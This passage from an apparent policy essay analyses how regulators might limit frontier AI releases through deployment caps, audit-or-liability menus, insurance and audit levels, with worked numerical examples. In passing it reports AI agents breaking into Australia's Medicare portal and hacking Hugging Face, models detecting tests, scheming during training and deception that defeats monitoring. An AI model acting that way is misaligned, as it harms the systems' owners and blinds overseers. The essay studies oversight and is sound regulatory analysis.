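The regulator could instead ask the developer for s and act on the answer. If the regulator believed the answer, the developer would add 0.2 to the truth, and if the regulator subtracted 0.2 to correct for this, the developer would add more. Crawford and Sobel (1982) show in *Strategic Information Transmission* that when the regulator cannot check the answer and does what it thinks best after hearing it, the developer in effect reports only which of several ranges s falls in. With these numbers there are at most two ranges, below 0.1 and above 0.1, and the regulator responds with the midpoints, 0.05 and 0.55. A developer with s = 0.1 wants a scale of 0.3, which is exactly halfway between the two, so it has no preference. Developers with riskier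 models prefer 0.05 and those with safer models prefer 0.55, so none of them gains by lying. The expected loss is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or 0.061, so asking helps a little, because it identifies the riskiest models.

If the regulator gives the developer full discretion, the developer always chooses s + 0.2 and the loss is always 0.040. This is better than acting on the developer's answers because, although the developer's bias still causes a loss, the scale now responds fully to the developer's information.

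A cap at 0.8 does better still. Developers with s below 0.6 still choose s + 0.2, which is under the cap, so their loss remains 0.040. Developers with s above 0.6 all choose 0.8, which is slightly too wide a release for some and slightly too narrow for others, and their average loss is only 0.013. Since 60% of models are in the lower group, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.040 + 0.4 × 0.013, or 0.029.

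This cap restrains only the safest models. A developer whose model has s = 0.1 releases it at 0.3, which is three times the scale the public wants but still well below the cap. To restrain that developer, the regulator would need a cap below 0.3, which would also hold back nearly every other model. A cap that low isn't worth it with squared losses, but it may be if releasing a dangerous model too widely is much worse than holding back a safe one.

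### Finding the best cap

Suppose the developer wants s + b, where b is its bias, and the regulator sets a cap k. A slightly higher cap affects only developers already at the cap, whose models have s between k − b and 1. The wider release helps the public if s is above k and harms it if s is below k. With squared losses, the gains and harms balance when k equals the average s in this group, (k − b + 1)/2, which gives k = 1 − b. The expected loss is then b² − (4/3)b³.

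As the bias b grows, the cap falls and constrains more developers. At b = 0.5 the cap is 0.5, and even the developer of the most dangerous model wants a scale at least that large. Every developer therefore chooses 0.5, as if the regulator had fixed the scale. For any larger bias, a scale of 0.5 for everyone is still the best the regulator can achieve, so letting developers choose has no benefit once b reaches 0.5.

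| Developer's bias b | Loss with scale fixed at 0.5 | Loss when acting on unverified answers | Loss under full discretion | Best cap | Loss under best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

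Asking the developer what it knows stops working at a bias of 0.25, when the lower of the two ranges shrinks to nothing. Full discretion becomes worse than a fixed scale at a bias of about 0.29. Between 0.29 and 0.5, a cap is the only one of these rules that uses what the developer knows and still does better than a fixed scale.

The regulator has to know the bias to set the cap, but a moderate mistake adds little to the loss. If it sets the cap at 0.8 and the bias is really 0.3, the loss is 0.057, compared with 0.054 under the best cap. If the bias is 0.4, the loss is 0.088, and a fixed scale would have been slightly better.

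The regulator also has to keep its word, like the homeowner with her driller. If developers expect it to work out s from their choice and then cut the release, the choice becomes another unverified answer. In this example, the ability to make a binding promise is worth the difference between 0.061 and 0.029. *Relational delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) studies decision-makers who can bind themselves only partly. It finds that when the bias is small, allowing everything below a threshold is best for any smooth distribution of the facts.

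### Could a more complicated permitted set do better?

A regulator could allow small and large releases but ban medium ones, or allow only three particular scales, instead of allowing everything up to a limit. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) characterises the best set of choices to permit when the decision-maker cannot promise payments. According to Amador and Bagwell, the paper assumes quadratic preferences, as in the worked example. A single unbroken range is best when the two sides' preferences are similar enough.

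In the worked example, a gap in the permitted range does harm because it makes the outcome more variable. Suppose the regulator keeps the cap at 0.8 but bans scales between 0.4 and 0.6. Developers who would have chosen a scale in the gap move to its nearer end. They still exceed the public's preferred scale by 0.2 on average, but the excess now ranges from 0.1 to 0.3. Because the public's loss is the square of the excess, the average loss across these developers rises from 0.040 to 0.043.

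This argument relies on all levels of safety being equally likely. Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, gives an example where it fails. Translated into deployment scales, half of all models are suited to a scale of 0.4 and half to 0.9, and the bias is 0.1. If the regulator allows only 0.4 and 0.9, the developer of the riskier model prefers 0.5 but chooses 0.4, and the developer of the safer model prefers 1 but chooses 0.9. Both models are deployed at the scale that suits them, so the loss is zero. Under the best cap, 0.9, the developer of the riskier model chooses 0.5, so the expected loss is 0.005. Jia shows that a cap is also not optimal when safety can take any value but clusters closely enough around the two points.

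This approach works only if the two permitted release scales are more than twice the bias apart. Otherwise, the developer of a riskier model will find the higher scale closer to what it wants. The approach could suit AI if models either have some dangerous ability or clearly lack it. A regulator that believed this could permit only a narrow release and a wide one. If it were wrong and most models fell in between, it would have banned the medium-sized releases that suited them.

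### Price caps when the firm can leave

In the worked example, the developer never walks away. Amador and Bagwell add the possibility of exit to Baron and Myerson's problem of regulating a monopolist with a secret unit cost. The regulator knows the demand for the product and any fixed cost. It can restrict the price but can't tax or subsidise, and a firm that would lose money shuts down.

If firms had to produce even at a loss, the regulator would set the price cap as before, so that it was right on average for the firms it restrained. But firms can leave, and those with the highest costs would do so because they could not break even under that cap. The regulator therefore decides which is the highest-cost firm worth keeping and sets the cap at that firm's average cost, so that the firm just breaks even.

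Suppose customers buy 10 − p units at price p and the firm's unit cost is either $2 or $6, with no fixed costs. With a cap of $6, the firm always produces. It charges $6 even if its cost is $2, because $6 is then its monopoly price. With a cap of $2, a firm with a cost of $6 leaves the market, but a firm with a cost of $2 sells 8 units at $2 instead of 4 units at $6. A regulator that counts a dollar of profit as fifty cents values the $6 cap at $16 if the cost is low and $8 if it is high. It values the $2 cap at $32 if the cost is low and nothing if it is high. If the two costs are equally likely, the lower cap is better, even though customers get nothing half the time. The higher cap is better only if the cost is high more than two-thirds of the time.

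Amador and Bagwell show that a price cap beats every other set of permitted prices, including sets with gaps, if high costs are at least as likely as low ones and customers don't gain too much from swings in output. With linear demand, the first condition is enough when the regulator gives profit the same weight as consumers' gains. If profit counts for less, high costs have to be more likely than low ones, by a margin that depends on the weight. When a 1% price increase always reduces sales by the same percentage, a cap can be best even if high costs are somewhat less likely. These conditions are sufficient, so a cap may also be best in other cases.

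Whether the regulator should drive out high-cost firms also depends on demand. If a 1% price rise always cuts demand by the same percentage, the regulator should keep all firms when high costs are at least as likely as low ones. With linear demand, equally likely costs, equal weights and some fixed cost, Amador and Bagwell find that the regulator should set the price cap low enough that every remaining firm charges the cap. This drives out some high-cost firms, unless all firms would have charged the same price under a cap that kept everyone.

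Here the firm's costs are given, and a price cap is the best rule for a regulator that doesn't know them. The usual argument for price caps is instead that a firm under a cap keeps what it saves and so tries to cut costs.

For AI, the nearest equivalent of this price cap is a minimum safeguard, which forces the developer to provide more protection than it would like, just as the cap forces the monopolist to supply more. The regulator would set the minimum so that, of the developers it wants to keep, the one with the highest safety costs just breaks even. A monopolist with low costs may choose to charge less than the cap, but a developer with low monitoring costs may have no reason to do more than the minimum. If monitoring brings developers no benefit, they all do exactly what the rule requires, and the regulator learns nothing about their costs.

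### Allowing more for a charge

A regulator that can levy charges but not pay subsidies can let firms exceed a limit if they pay to do so. Wei and Zou's rule sets no tax up to a benchmark price and a rising tax above it. Firms with very low costs charge their usual monopoly price, if that is below the benchmark. Firms with middling costs charge the benchmark price, and firms with high costs charge more and pay the tax. The tax may drive the firms with the highest costs out of the market.

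Wei and Zou illustrate this with customers who buy 1 − p units at price p. There is no tax if the firm charges 0.5 or less. Above that, customers also pay a tax on each unit equal to half the excess. A firm with a unit cost of 0.6 could not produce under a hard cap of 0.5. Under the tax, it charges about 0.72 and some customers still buy the product, paying about 0.83 including tax. This is slightly more than the 0.80 an unregulated monopolist would have charged. If the firm's cost is 0.4, customers pay 0.675, which is less than the unregulated price of 0.70 but well above the 0.50 they would have paid under the hard cap. The tax keeps high-cost firms in business, but customers of other firms lose some of the benefit of a strict limit.

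Wei and Zou prove that this kind of rule is best under several assumptions:

- The regulator can improve on leaving the firm alone.
- High costs are no more likely than low ones, and the distribution of costs meets a further smoothness condition.
- Demand becomes proportionally more sensitive to price as the price rises.
- Fixed costs are small.

Their assumption about costs is the reverse of Amador and Bagwell's, although both hold if all costs are equally likely. Whether a regulator should intervene at all can also depend on whether it can tax. With linear demand, equally likely costs, equal weights and no fixed cost, a regulator that can't tax should leave the monopolist alone, while one that can tax should use a progressive cap.

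A similar rule for AI might let a developer release a model freely to a certain number of users and charge it for each additional user. In the worked example, suppose the developer's own loss is the squared gap from its preferred scale, measured in money. A charge of 0.4 per unit of scale then makes it choose exactly s, which removes the regulator's loss, while the cap leaves a loss of 0.029. But the charge works only because a developer with a safer model already wants a wider release, and because the regulator knows how much the developer would pay for it.

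### Drawing the cap by lot

The cap of 0.8 comes from assuming that all levels of safety are equally likely. Jia asks what the regulator should do if it knows only the average level of safety. As in the worked example, losses are squared, the bias is constant and known, and the developer cannot leave. The regulator judges each rule by its highest expected loss across all distributions with that average.

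When s averages 0.5 and the bias is 0.2, giving the developer full discretion results in a loss of 0.040, and no fixed cap guarantees a smaller one. A cap of 0.8 has no effect if all models have s = 0.5, because their developers choose 0.7. A cap of 0.5 would be perfect in that case, but it does badly if half the models have s = 0 and the other half have s = 1.

Jia proves that the regulator can do better by drawing the cap at random and announcing it before the developer chooses. In the example, the cap is 1 in half of the draws and 0.5 in about 4% of them. Otherwise it falls between the two, with higher values more likely. This rule guarantees a loss of no more than 0.037 whatever the distribution, and no other rule without payments can guarantee a smaller loss.

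That is a small improvement, and the random cap does worse than a fixed cap of 0.8 if the regulator's original guess was right. If all levels of safety really are equally likely, the random cap has an expected loss of 0.035, compared with 0.029 for the fixed cap. A lottery would also be hard to defend to a developer that drew 0.5 while its rival drew 1. Jia acknowledges that lotteries over legal limits are uncommon, and suggests that tiered approvals or randomised allowances could play a similar role.

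The result applies when the regulator does not know how safe models tend to be, but the developer knows exactly how safe its own model is. A regulator of frontier AI may also not know how much the developer has learned from its tests. Jia treats that case separately, and the lottery has no advantage in it. In the worst case, the developer has learned nothing, so its choice contains no information. In the example, a developer that knows only the average would choose 0.7 under the cap of 0.8, for an expected loss of 0.123. Fixing the scale at 0.5 guarantees an expected loss of no more than 0.083, and no rule can guarantee a lower one.

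The less a developer learns from its tests, for instance because its models detect that they are being tested, the weaker the case for giving it discretion. Few regulators would plan for the extreme case, in which the developer has learned nothing.

### What could a cap on AI limit?

Amador and Bagwell, Wei and Zou, and Jia make no claims about AI, so a regulator applying their results would first have to decide what to limit. A cap is attractive partly because the regulator only needs to observe whether the developer stays within it, which is usually easier than finding out how dangerous the model is.

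The number of users is easy to count, and it is a reasonable measure of risk when harm grows with use, as it might with bad medical advice. It tracks risk poorly when a single skilled attacker can do most of the damage, or when the model causes harm unprompted. The OpenAI model that broke into Australia's Medicare portal had no outside users, so OpenAI would have complied with even the strictest cap on users.

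Access tiers are more practical than a continuous scale. The tiers could be the developer's own staff, vetted organisations, paying customers and everyone, and the regulator would set the highest tier that a given class of model may reach. Tiers are coarser, but they need not add much to the expected loss. In the worked example, a regulator that permits only scales of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 has an expected loss of 0.033, compared with 0.029 under the best cap and 0.040 under full discretion.

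A cap on functions would limit what the model can do, such as browsing the internet, running code or acting for hours without approval. It could also cover models in training, where a cap on users has no effect. OpenAI imposed such a limit on itself when it resumed training its most capable systems with their internet access cut off. But combinations of functions don't have a single ranking from less to more freedom. For example, it isn't obvious whether a model that runs code offline has more or less freedom than one that browses but can't run code. The results about caps assume that the choices can be put in one order, so they don't automatically apply to a list of permitted combinations.

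The regulator can also make the cap depend on safeguards, for example by allowing public release only if the developer monitors all tool use. Each developer then chooses its own combination of release breadth and safeguards. Unlike a plain minimum safeguard requirement, this lets a developer with high monitoring costs choose a narrower release instead.

### Do developers of dangerous models want smaller releases?

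The worked example assumes that the developer's bias is the same for every model, which is probably wrong for AI. Developers of safe models want roughly what the public wants, which is a wide release. Developers' interests conflict with the public's when a model is dangerous, because the harm falls mostly on people other than the developer.

Suppose instead that the developer wants a scale some fraction of the way from s to 1, say 30%. A developer with s = 0.9 then wants 0.93, and one with s = 0.1 wants 0.37. Under full discretion the expected loss is 0.030, about the same as under the best cap in the original example. But here no cap below 1 reduces this loss, because a cap would mostly restrict safe models, whose developers want a scale only slightly too large.

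If the fraction is 50%, the expected loss is 0.083 under full discretion, under a fixed scale of 0.5 and under any cap between 0.5 and 1. If the fraction is higher, the best cap is 0.5, and all developers choose a scale of exactly 0.5. So in this version a cap never does better than the better of full discretion and a fixed scale. The regulator has to judge whether what developers want is closer to what the public wants or to the widest possible release, and then either give them full discretion or fix the scale itself.

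Jia suggests extending the theory to a bias that varies with the facts, and warns that the random cap may then no longer be best. For AI regulation, learning how developers' wishes change with danger seems more important than refining the cap. Decisions like OpenAI's to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra are some evidence that developers hold back riskier models, but outsiders can't tell how strong this tendency is because they can't see which risky models developers released anyway.

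### When releasing too much is far worse than releasing too little

With squared losses, a release that is too wide by 0.2 is as bad as one that is too narrow by 0.2. Jia says the quadratic form is mainly for tractability. But for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, holding back a safe version deprives the public of some useful software, while releasing a dangerous one could kill many people.

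If the bias is again constant and the loss from releasing too widely is multiplied by m, the best cap falls from 1 − b to 1 − b√m, because raising the cap does m times as much harm for models that are already released too widely. With a bias of 0.2, the best cap is 0.6 if m is 4 and 0.2 if m is 16. At a cap of 0.2, even the developer of the most dangerous model wants at least the permitted scale, so every developer chooses the cap and discretion has no value. Once m is large enough for this to happen, the best cap is 1/(1 + √m), whatever the bias. If releasing too widely is 100 times as bad as releasing too narrowly, that cap is 0.09.

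A rare catastrophe can change the answer more abruptly. Suppose again that the weights are equal and the bias is 0.2, but that one model in 1,000 causes an additional loss of 200 if its release exceeds a scale of 0.3. Nobody, including the developer, can tell which models are dangerous. Under the cap of 0.8, 90% of models go above 0.3, which raises the expected loss by 0.18 to 0.209. A cap of 0.3 prevents the catastrophe and has an expected loss of 0.121, nearly all of it from holding back safe models, so the stricter cap is better. But if only one model in 10,000 is dangerous, the expected loss under the cap of 0.8 is 0.047, less than half that under the stricter cap.

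The regulator's choice between a cap that barely restrains developers and one that determines most of their decisions can therefore depend on whether a probability is 0.1% or 0.01%. There have been too few frontier models to estimate such a probability from experience. A regulator could start with the strict cap and loosen it as evidence arrives, but a permanent cap has to be based on a guess.

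## Can a choice between audit and liability make developers reveal their risk?

A regulator cannot use fees alone to separate safe developers from risky ones when both earn the same from a wider release. But an auditor is more likely to find a problem with a risky model, and such a model is also more likely to cause harm for which its developer can be sued. The regulator can use both differences to tell developers apart by offering them a choice between audit and liability.

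In March 2026 the Harvard economist Roland Fryer argued in *The Economics of Regulating AI* that rules often backfire when the regulator can't see a company's costs, motives or daily behaviour. He says he works with companies that dropped hiring algorithms more meritocratic than human judgment, because the legal risk wasn't worth it. Under his alternative, as the blogger aritang summarises it, an AI company would choose between two tracks. On the audit track, it would face lighter rules but open itself fully to a certified auditor. On the liability track, it would disclose nothing but be strictly liable, which means paying for any harm it causes even if it was not at fault.

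Strict liability would be a substantial change in the United States. According to an essay in Noema, AI developers there are generally liable only if a plaintiff proves they failed to take well-established precautions.

### What each type would choose

The following numbers are invented. A model either causes harm of 100 or causes none. The probability of harm is 1% if the developer is safe and 10% if it is risky, and only the developer knows which it is. On the liability track, the developer pays for the harm if it happens. The audit track costs 0.2 and exempts the developer from liability, but a developer that the auditor flags as risky pays a fine. The auditor flags 80% of risky developers and, by mistake, 5% of safe ones. With a fine of 14, the expected costs are:

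| Developer | Audit track | Liability track |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.2 + 5% × 14 = 0.9 | 1% × 100 = 1 |
| Risky | 0.2 + 80% × 14 = 11.4 | 10% × 100 = 10 |

The safe developer chooses the audit and the risky one chooses liability, so the regulator learns which is which.

The choice reveals a developer's risk only if the fine is between 12.25 and 16. Below 12.25, the audit track costs the risky developer less than the 10 it would pay under liability, so both types choose the audit. Above 16, false alarms make the audit track cost the safe developer more than the 1 it would pay under liability, so both choose liability.

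If developers can always pay for the harm they cause, strict liability for everyone would already make each developer bear its full expected harm, so it isn't obvious why the regulator should offer the audit track. The menu saves the safe developer 0.1 but requires an audit that costs 0.2. Its main benefit is that the regulator learns which models are risky before anyone is hurt, so the menu is worth having only if the regulator can make good use of that information.

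A third type of developer would make the choice less informative. A developer whose model has only a 0.1% chance of causing harm expects to pay 0.1 in damages, which is less than the audit costs, so it chooses liability too. A developer on the liability track may therefore be very dangerous or hardly dangerous at all.

### How accurate does the audit have to be?

If the auditor wrongly flags 10% of safe developers instead of 5%, the safe developer chooses the audit only if the fine is below 8. The risky developer still avoids the audit only if the fine is above 12.25, so no fine satisfies both conditions. With a fine of 10, the safe developer accepts liability and the risky one chooses the audit to gain the exemption, which is the opposite of what the regulator intends.

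Without other charges or subsidies, a menu like this can work only if the audit distinguishes the types more sharply than their accident risks do. In the original example, the risky developer is 10 times as likely as the safe one to cause harm and 16 times as likely to be flagged, so the audit meets this condition. With more false alarms, the risky developer is only 8 times as likely to be flagged, and the menu fails. The fine has to cost the risky developer 9.8 on average to deter it, so it would cost the safe developer an eighth as much, or about 1.2, which is more than the 1 it would pay in damages.

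This condition is hard for an AI audit to meet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The dates and costs are the paper's rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Auditor's access | Can detect | Can miss | Feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months with one system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Any deliberate concealment | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
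| AAL-2 | Months, with internal records and staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked test results | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with access to all models and decisions | Most concealment, large hidden training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
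| AAL-4 | Continuous, with checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, even small hidden runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The cost of the audit looks manageable. If one unit in the example is $10 million, the harm is $1 billion and the audit costs $2 million, enough to pay for an AAL-2 audit.

Audit accuracy is the bigger problem. Fryer's menu relies on an audit ruining any developer with something to hide, but Brundage and colleagues think audits at the two lower levels are unlikely to catch intentional deception. They consider AAL-3 at least very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. Audits at the lower levels could still support a menu for dangers that show up in standard tests whether or not the developer is candid, such as a model's ability to write working attack code. They are much less suited to dangers a developer could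 conceal by withholding a document or not disclosing a training run.

The pilots so far have mostly tested whether auditors can get access. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes an August 2026 pilot by AVERI, an auditing institute that Brundage leads. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, inside a secure computing environment that hid AVERI's questions from Google and the model's parameters from AVERI. Google received the results in confidence, and no safety score was published. AVERI could not inspect all the code, and Google's own services verified part of the set-up. The pilot showed that an outsider can test a model without showing the developer the questions, which makes them harder to prepare for.

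MINT Research also describes a review by METR, an independent evaluator, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose during training. Apollo Research argues that auditors need to see what happens during training, because signs of scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) may appear then and be gone from the finished model.

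Neither pilot shows how often an auditor would flag a risky developer or a safe one, and a regulator needs both rates to set the fine. The rates could be estimated by giving auditors a mix of clean models and models with planted faults. That would measure how well auditors find faults in models, but not how well they detect when a company is lying to them.

### Who chooses the auditor?

Even an accurate audit helps the regulator only if the auditor is willing to report what it finds. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that, in the leading proposals of this kind, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. An auditor with a reputation for strictness might then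 lose clients.

How a lenient auditor affects the menu depends on which developers it spares. If it flags only 60% of risky developers but still flags 5% of safe ones, the menu fails, because the fine would have to be above 16.3 to deter the risky type and below 16 to attract the safe type. If the auditor instead becomes a quarter less likely to flag either type, the regulator can make up for the leniency with any fine between about 16.3 and 21.3. The first case seems more likely, because risky developers have more to gain from a lenient auditor and will look harder for one.

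Financial auditing has the same problem. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting companies certify themselves. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers, and that standard terms of engagement prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit.

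According to MINT Research, Brundage has also suggested that developers could pay for audits without choosing the auditor. For instance, the regulator could assign auditors at random and collect the fee from the developer. This removes the auditor's most direct reason to be lenient, but there are so few frontier developers that an auditor may still worry about offending a future employer. AVERI itself refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of their models.

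### What if the developer can't pay for the harm?

The liability track deters a risky developer only if the developer can pay. Suppose the harm is still 100 but each developer can pay at most 20. The safe developer then expects to pay 0.2 on the liability track, and the risky one expects to pay 2. Since the audit alone costs 0.2, any fine makes the safe developer prefer liability. If the fine is above 2.25, the risky developer prefers liability too. If the fine is lower, the risky developer takes the audit, which is the opposite of what the regulator intended. With the original audit, the menu works only if developers can pay at least 50, or half of the harm.

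*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984) analyses a weakness of liability together with the main weakness of regulation. People or firms can spend money on care to make an accident less likely. Each knows how much harm its accident would do, but the regulator knows only how harm varies across them. Under liability, a firm takes too little care if the harm exceeds its assets or if victims might not sue. Under regulation, the regulator must set one standard for everyone, which is too strict for firms that could do little harm and too lax for those that could do a lot.

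Shavell finds that it is often best to use both. The regulator sets a lower standard than it would without liability, and the threat of damages leads the more dangerous firms to go beyond it. In a numerical example in the 1983 working-paper version, the harm from an accident is equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $100,000:

| Firm's assets | Chance of being sued | Better of the two if used alone | Best standard of care if used alone | Best standard if combined with liability |
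|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $86.12 | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $86.12 | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | $86.12 |

In the first row, the standard affects only firms that would do less than about $13,000 of harm, because liability makes all the others spend more than $70. In the last row, liability is so weak that no firm does more than the standard requires, so adding it to regulation makes no difference. Frontier AI is closer to the last row for harms far larger than a developer's assets.

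This is also a criticism of Fryer's menu, because Shavell's firms face both regulation and liability, while Fryer's choose between an audit and liability. An earlier version of the paper by Guerreiro and colleagues similarly found that mandatory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome when tests are cheap, even if developers have limited liability. Fathom, which advocates independent verification, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that outside checks should be compulsory where the stakes are catastrophic and voluntary for lesser harms. Under Fryer's menu, the riskiest developers would choose liability, so no auditor would see them.

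A regulator could keep the menu and fix this by adding a small fee for the liability track. If the fee is 0.2 and developers can pay at most 20, any fine between 2.5 and 4 separates the types. But the risky developer then pays only 2.2 on average for an expected harm of 10. The regulator would know that the model was dangerous but would have given its developer little reason to hold it back.

Limiting releases on the liability track would be better. Suppose a limited release halves the chance of harm and costs the developer 2 in profit. The liability track then costs the safe developer 2.1 and the risky one 3, so any fine between 3.5 and the maximum of 20 separates them. The limit also cuts the expected harm from the risky model from 10 to 5. It solves the problem of the developer with a 0.1% risk too, since that developer now prefers the audit to avoid losing 2 in profit.

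The cap applies only to developers who decline an audit, and the regulator must commit to it before developers choose.

### Requiring insurance instead

AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance as an alternative to auditors that developers hire. The insurer would risk its own capital, so it would have a financial reason to find out how dangerous a model is. Insurance would also give victims access to more money than the developer has.

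In the example, suppose 20% of developers are risky and every developer must insure for the full 100. An insurer that can't tell the types apart has to charge everyone at least 2.8 to cover its expected claims, so safe developers subsidise risky ones. If it uses the original audit, it can charge about 8.2 to a developer that the auditor flags and 1.45 to one that the auditor clears, plus the cost of the audit. Risky developers then pay about 6.9 on average and safe developers about 1.8. The premiums make developers bear much of the difference in risk even if they can pay only 20 themselves, and developers don't have to reveal their type by choosing a track.

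Trout (2024) proposed a government-run version, in which developers of large models would pay a risk-based fee for every training run, preferably tied to the computing used. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, makes a broader case for insurers as private regulators. He now works for an AI insurer, though he says he finished the underlying research before joining. He notes that early nuclear insurers had hardly any accident data, but their estimate of one serious incident in 400 reactor years turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in 20,000.

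Insurers sometimes respond to risk in ways that don't improve safety. Trout acknowledges that after some cyberattacks, insurers have provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, because the findings might have been evidence of negligence. This reduced the risk of paying damages but made the next attack harder to prevent. Trout recommends disclosure rules and no-fault liability for catastrophes, which would reduce the incentive to hide evidence.

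Insurers are mostly retreating from AI. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages from corporate policies. OpenAI reportedly can't get more than about $300 million of cover, and specialist AI policies usually stop at $25–50 million. One of the main reasons for the retreat is that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurers also lack trusted third-party assessments of catastrophic risks, according to Fortune (2026). So insurance needs good audits too, although it gives the party paying for them a better reason to want accurate results.

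Insurers can also run out of money, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt them along with the developer. There are several proposals for raising more:

- Trout suggests a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies would own together, with compulsory cover through a joint pool if they fail to set one up.
- Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes making rivals share the liability that a failed developer can't pay, which would give each company a reason to watch the others.
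- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds as a possible condition for a licence. Investors put up money in advance, earn regular payments, and lose their money if a defined disaster occurs.

With a bond, the money is already set aside when the disaster happens. But the bond covers only as much as investors are willing to lose, and someone still has to judge whether the defined disaster has occurred.

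### Developers that don't know their own risk

A developer that doesn't know its own risk can't reveal it by choosing between audit and liability. aritang raises this problem for start-ups that are still learning how their systems behave, and it also applies to large developers whose models behave differently in tests than in use.

Suppose again that developers can pay in full, but one of them knows only that 20% of models like its own are risky. It expects to pay 2.8 on the liability track. On the audit track, it has a 20% chance of being flagged, so its expected cost is 0.2 plus a fifth of the fine. It chooses the audit if the fine is below 13. With a fine of 12.5, developers that know their type still separate as intended, and those that don't know choose the audit. The regulator should want this, because the auditor may find what the developer missed. With a fine of 14, the developers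 that don't know would choose liability, and their models would not be audited.

However, the menu gives developers little reason to test their own models before choosing. With a fine of 12.5, knowing its type in advance would save a developer only 0.04 on average. A developer would gain more from testing if it could fix the faults it found, particularly on the liability track.

Shavell considers firms that misjudge their risk because they lack information the regulator has. If firms greatly underestimate the danger, they take too little care under liability, even if they could pay damages in full, and regulation may do better. This argument would apply to AI only if the regulator knew more than the developer about some aspect of the risk. The regulator might, for example, have classified information about how attackers use models, or incident reports from several companies.

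### Hidden effort on the audit track

aritang also notes that the problem gets harder when companies choose actions that the regulator can't see. A developer that has passed an audit and is exempt from liability has less reason to be careful. Suppose a safe developer can monitor its model after release for 0.4, and that without monitoring the chance of harm rises from 1% to 3%. Monitoring prevents an expected harm of 2, so it is clearly worthwhile for the public. A developer on the liability track would pay for it, but a developer on the audit track would not, unless the auditor is likely enough to notice.

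The regulator could make audited developers liable for a quarter of the harm. Without monitoring, the developer would expect to pay another 0.5 in damages, so it spends 0.4 on monitoring. The types still separate, but the fine now has to be between about 9.1 and 11. If audited developers were liable for more than half of the harm, the exemption would be worth too little for any fine to separate the types. Partial liability is closer to Shavell's combination of liability and regulation, but it weakens as the developer's ability to pay falls.

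Continuous auditing is the other remedy. Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest, reviews after releases and serious incidents, and periodic checks of slower-changing matters such as governance. An auditor that can see when a developer stops monitoring its model can penalise the developer without waiting for an accident.

### When is an audit worth its cost?

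*Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) studies a regulator that can pay to find out a firm's actual cost after setting the firm's price. The regulator should audit firms that claim high costs, and order a refund to customers if the costs turn out lower than the claim implied. It has no reason to audit a firm that claims low costs, since a firm gains nothing from understating its costs.

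In the earlier example of a monopolist with a unit cost of $2 or $4, the regulator set the high-cost price at $5 and had to leave a low-cost firm $10 in profit to make it report honestly. The regulator can avoid that payment if an audit would expose a lie and let it take back the $10. The two costs were equally likely and the regulator counted a dollar of profit as worth half a dollar, so avoiding the payment is worth $2.50 on average. The regulator has to audit only the half of firms that report high costs, so auditing is worthwhile if each audit costs less than $5.

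With a high-cost price of $4, the payment was $12, so an audit would be worth doing if it cost no more than $6. Baron and Besanko find that in an important case the regulator can set the price without considering the audit, but the decision to audit always depends on the price.

For AI, the regulator needs to check claims that a model is safe, because a dangerous developer would like to make that claim too. Under the menu for developers who can pay at most 20, those on the liability track may make only a limited release. Compared with giving every model a full release, this menu halves the expected harm from a risky model, which saves 5, and reduces its developer's profit by 2. The net gain is 3 for each risky model, while auditing costs 0.2 for each safe one. If profit counts in full and users lose nothing from the limit, the menu is worthwhile when more than about 6% of models are risky.

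Random audits can reduce the cost and still deter lying. If the regulator audits one in five developers on the audit track and sets the fine at 20, claiming to be safe costs a risky developer 3.24 on average, more than the 3 it would pay on the liability track. The menu is then worthwhile even if only a little over 1% of models are risky. But four in five developers that wrongly believe their models are safe would not be audited, so random audits are a poor way to find dangers that nobody knows about.

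## Can permission to deploy depend on evidence the developer produces itself?

With fees, caps and menus, a regulator infers what a developer knows from what it chooses. The regulator could instead ask to see the developer's test results. A developer can claim anything about its model, but it can only show or withhold a test result that outsiders can check. In theory, that may be enough for the regulator to learn everything without requiring disclosure or paying for it.

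### Why silence can count as bad news

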